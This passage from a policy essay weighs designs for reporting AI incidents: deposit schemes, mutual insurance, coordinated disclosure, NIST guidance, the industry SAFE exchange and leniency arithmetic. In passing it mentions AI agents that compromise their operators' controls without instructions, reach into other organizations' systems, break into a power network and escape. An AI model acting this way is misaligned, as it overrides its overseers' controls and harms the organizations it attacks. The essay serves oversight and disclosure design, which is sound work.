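Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still largely decide what to report, when and how after their models misbehave. Researchers began proposing alternatives well before the incidents of 2026.

Under Kolt and colleagues' framework, developers would tell the government how they train their models. They would also share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with independent experts and other participating developers. Only developers that contributed information would receive any. To reduce the fear of lawsuits, Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbors, modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation, that protect companies from liability arising from their participation. The framework would also let regulators punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

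Kolt and colleagues propose something like a refundable bond for a voluntary scheme. Each developer would pay a deposit in advance and get it back in installments as long as it took part in good faith. The threat of losing the deposit would penalize silence even where the law doesn't, so the scheme could cover dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer would forfeit a $100 million deposit if it were caught hiding a test result, and had a 30 percent chance of being caught. If it would also bear the cost of reporting once caught, it would report whenever that cost was less than about $43 million. Once it had recovered all but $20 million of the deposit, that limit would fall to about $9 million, so the scheme would need regular new deposits.

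In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) also proposes that developers put their own money at stake, through a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents. If a member hid a failure, its competitors could lose money, and they would be better able than most regulators to judge its excuses.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. It is modeled on cybersecurity, where researchers privately report a software flaw so that someone can fix it before criminals learn of it. A government coordinator would receive evidence of a capability and pass it to the agencies and companies that could prepare defenses. For example, if a developer found before release that its model was good at hacking, the government could use the same ability to find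 and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Many experts told O'Brien and colleagues that definitions of these capabilities were too vague. As a result, companies afraid of breaking the law might overwhelm the coordinator with reports, and companies that fear a report will fall outside a safe harbor might not report.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2024, proposes a voluntary national incident hub. The hub would probably be housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but does not regulate AI companies. Contributors could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff, and those willing to share a redacted report could see more of the data. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. Croxton and colleagues expect companies to take part partly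 because reporting earns favor with enforcement agencies, but that favor is of little use to a developer that has broken no law.

Neither plan has come about in its original form. O'Brien and colleagues based theirs partly on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The hub was likely to need money from Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supported the hub idea that same month. By September 2026 the group had joined a coalition telling senators that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

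In October 2026, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and began designing a process for them to do so. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also published voluntary guidance on reporting that month. It covers cases in which an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Developers can also report close calls. The federal guidance covers far more than the state laws do, but Hoefer warns that a candid report could show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when.

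Arnold and Llerena's reforms would widen the state reporting duties while making reports less burdensome. Developers could send a short notice first and the details after they had contained the incident. They could report less urgent matters periodically, and in some cases combine or anonymize reports. The agency could demand more information and change the rules as it learned which events mattered.

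GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, is the most direct recent call for leniency. It recommends piloting safe harbors for candid, early reports, along with independent investigations of serious incidents and a duty to report close calls. A pilot makes sense because nobody has tested whether AI developers would respond to leniency. The brief also notes that OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face breach.

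Companies have drafted their own scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports, look for recurring failures and recommend safeguards. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which opened the draft for comment on August 4, attributes it to Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group.

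Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the main terms of the proposed exchange. Members would report unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, breaches of confidential information and certain close calls. They would notify affected organizations as soon as possible and send the exchange a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a member would have to report even if its model had apparently mistaken a real target for a simulated one.

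SAFE offers no formal safe harbor. Under its draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish, an AI newsletter. SAFE may still appeal to firms whose models are seldom at fault and that want to learn from others. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, were not members of the alliance when it published the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The alliance has since joined the Linux Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2026).

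### Setting the terms

A heavier penalty for silence would do more to bring developers forward than a more generous pardon. Suppose the authority offers full immunity, but a developer that confesses still bears $50 million in collateral costs, which it would also bear if caught. If the chance of being caught is 30 percent, the penalty for silence has to reach about $117 million before the company prefers to report. The penalty has to reach $450 million if the chance is 10 percent, and about $33 million if it is 60 percent.

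Lawmakers can therefore choose between very large fines and closer inspection. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for independent examiners inside companies and real consequences for companies that hide known risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to set common rules on transparency and accountability and to support independent assessments.

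A duty to report can coexist with leniency if the law treats failing to report and the original breach as separate offenses. California could impose a $117 million penalty for hiding a broken safety promise, and no penalty for breaking it if the company reports the breach within 15 days. The law would have to make compulsory reports explicitly eligible for this credit, because the Justice Department's older instructions to prosecutors are based on the opposite assumption. Requiring reports may also encourage honesty, as it did in Friesen and Gangadharan's experiment.

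A duty to report works best for events that a law can define in advance, such as the theft of a model, and is poorly suited to an odd test result that might mean nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between formal incident reports, which usually arise from a legal duty, and the informal exchange of information that companies find useful. Keeping both channels would let an engineer mention an odd result without first deciding whether it qualifies as an incident.

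The informal channel could be more trustworthy if an independent body received the reports. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may not want to hear about failures that reflect badly on its own work, while an agency that does not regulate the industry has less to hide. Companies cooperate with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, partly because they want to see what it learns.

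A body that receives reports but has no power to punish cannot offer leniency on its own. NASA's aviation reporting system works because the FAA agreed to forgo certain penalties. A similar body for AI would need agreements with federal prosecutors, several state attorneys general and the European Commission. If any of them refused, a developer would have to weigh the risk of a fine from that authority before reporting anything.

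Limits on lawsuits would reduce C, but could harm victims. SAFE members would have to preserve prompts, records of what the agent did and the credentials it used, and TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same material. Lawmakers could keep the incident report out of court but leave the underlying records available, so that the company would not have to give plaintiffs a written admission and victims could still prove their case. If the law protected the records too, it would have the same main fault as the state audit privileges, which can hide evidence of the violation itself.

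Antitrust law limits how much the confessing company pays. Congress spared leniency applicants triple damages but left them liable for the harm they caused. An AI law could likewise protect developers from punitive damages if they report promptly, while still requiring them to compensate anyone their models injured. This would help most where juries might award large punitive sums, but it would not bring back customers who left.

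Taking part in a reporting system may also help a company defend itself. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, argues that a company has evidence that it acted reasonably if it learned from reported incidents and made improvements. But the same record would damage a company that reported a failure and then ignored it.

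### Recklessness, hazardous information and empty promises

Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would give AI companies the kind of immunity that pilots receive, especially after the escapes of 2026. Some failures also do not deserve immunity. If a developer ignores repeated alarms and confesses only after an attack, a full pardon would leave it with little penalty for taking the risk. The FAA excludes reckless violations for this reason.

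Excluding the worst failures from leniency gives the companies responsible no reason to come forward. A partial discount, like the one federal prosecutors offer when there are aggravating circumstances, preserves some of the incentive. The government also gives up less than the full fine. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, waiving a $600 million fine costs it $30 million on average, and it learns of a failure it would probably have missed. But the fine's deterrent effect came entirely from that expected $30 million, so a company that escapes the fine should at least have to repair the fault and compensate the victims.

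Reports could also spread dangerous knowledge. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power network might help someone repeat the attack, and a central store of such accounts would attract spies. Kolt and colleagues would give each recipient only the information it needs. A power company needs to know which weakness to fix, and other developers need to know which safeguard failed, but neither needs the complete method. O'Brien and colleagues would warn defenders before the public for the same reason.

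Confidentiality can protect a company's reputation as easily as it protects the public. In CircleID, the former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina suggests keeping reports confidential but publishing their lessons by default. Exceptions would be narrow, documented and temporary, and the company involved could object to publication but not make the decision alone. Publishing the lessons would matter most for failures like the gap in Anthropic's filters, where other developers could check for the same fault without learning how to exploit it.

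The objection that leniency offers developers little without liability is largely correct for the United States today. A $1 million fine cannot outweigh what a developer could lose by making a serious disclosure, and most dangerous capabilities carry no fine. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop that would give force to developers' other obligations. If lawmakers grant broad immunity before they create meaningful duties, they protect developers from lawsuits in exchange for reports that some would have made anyway. Europe's fines are already large enough to bargain with, so the Commission could now test a published discount for developers that disclose violations.
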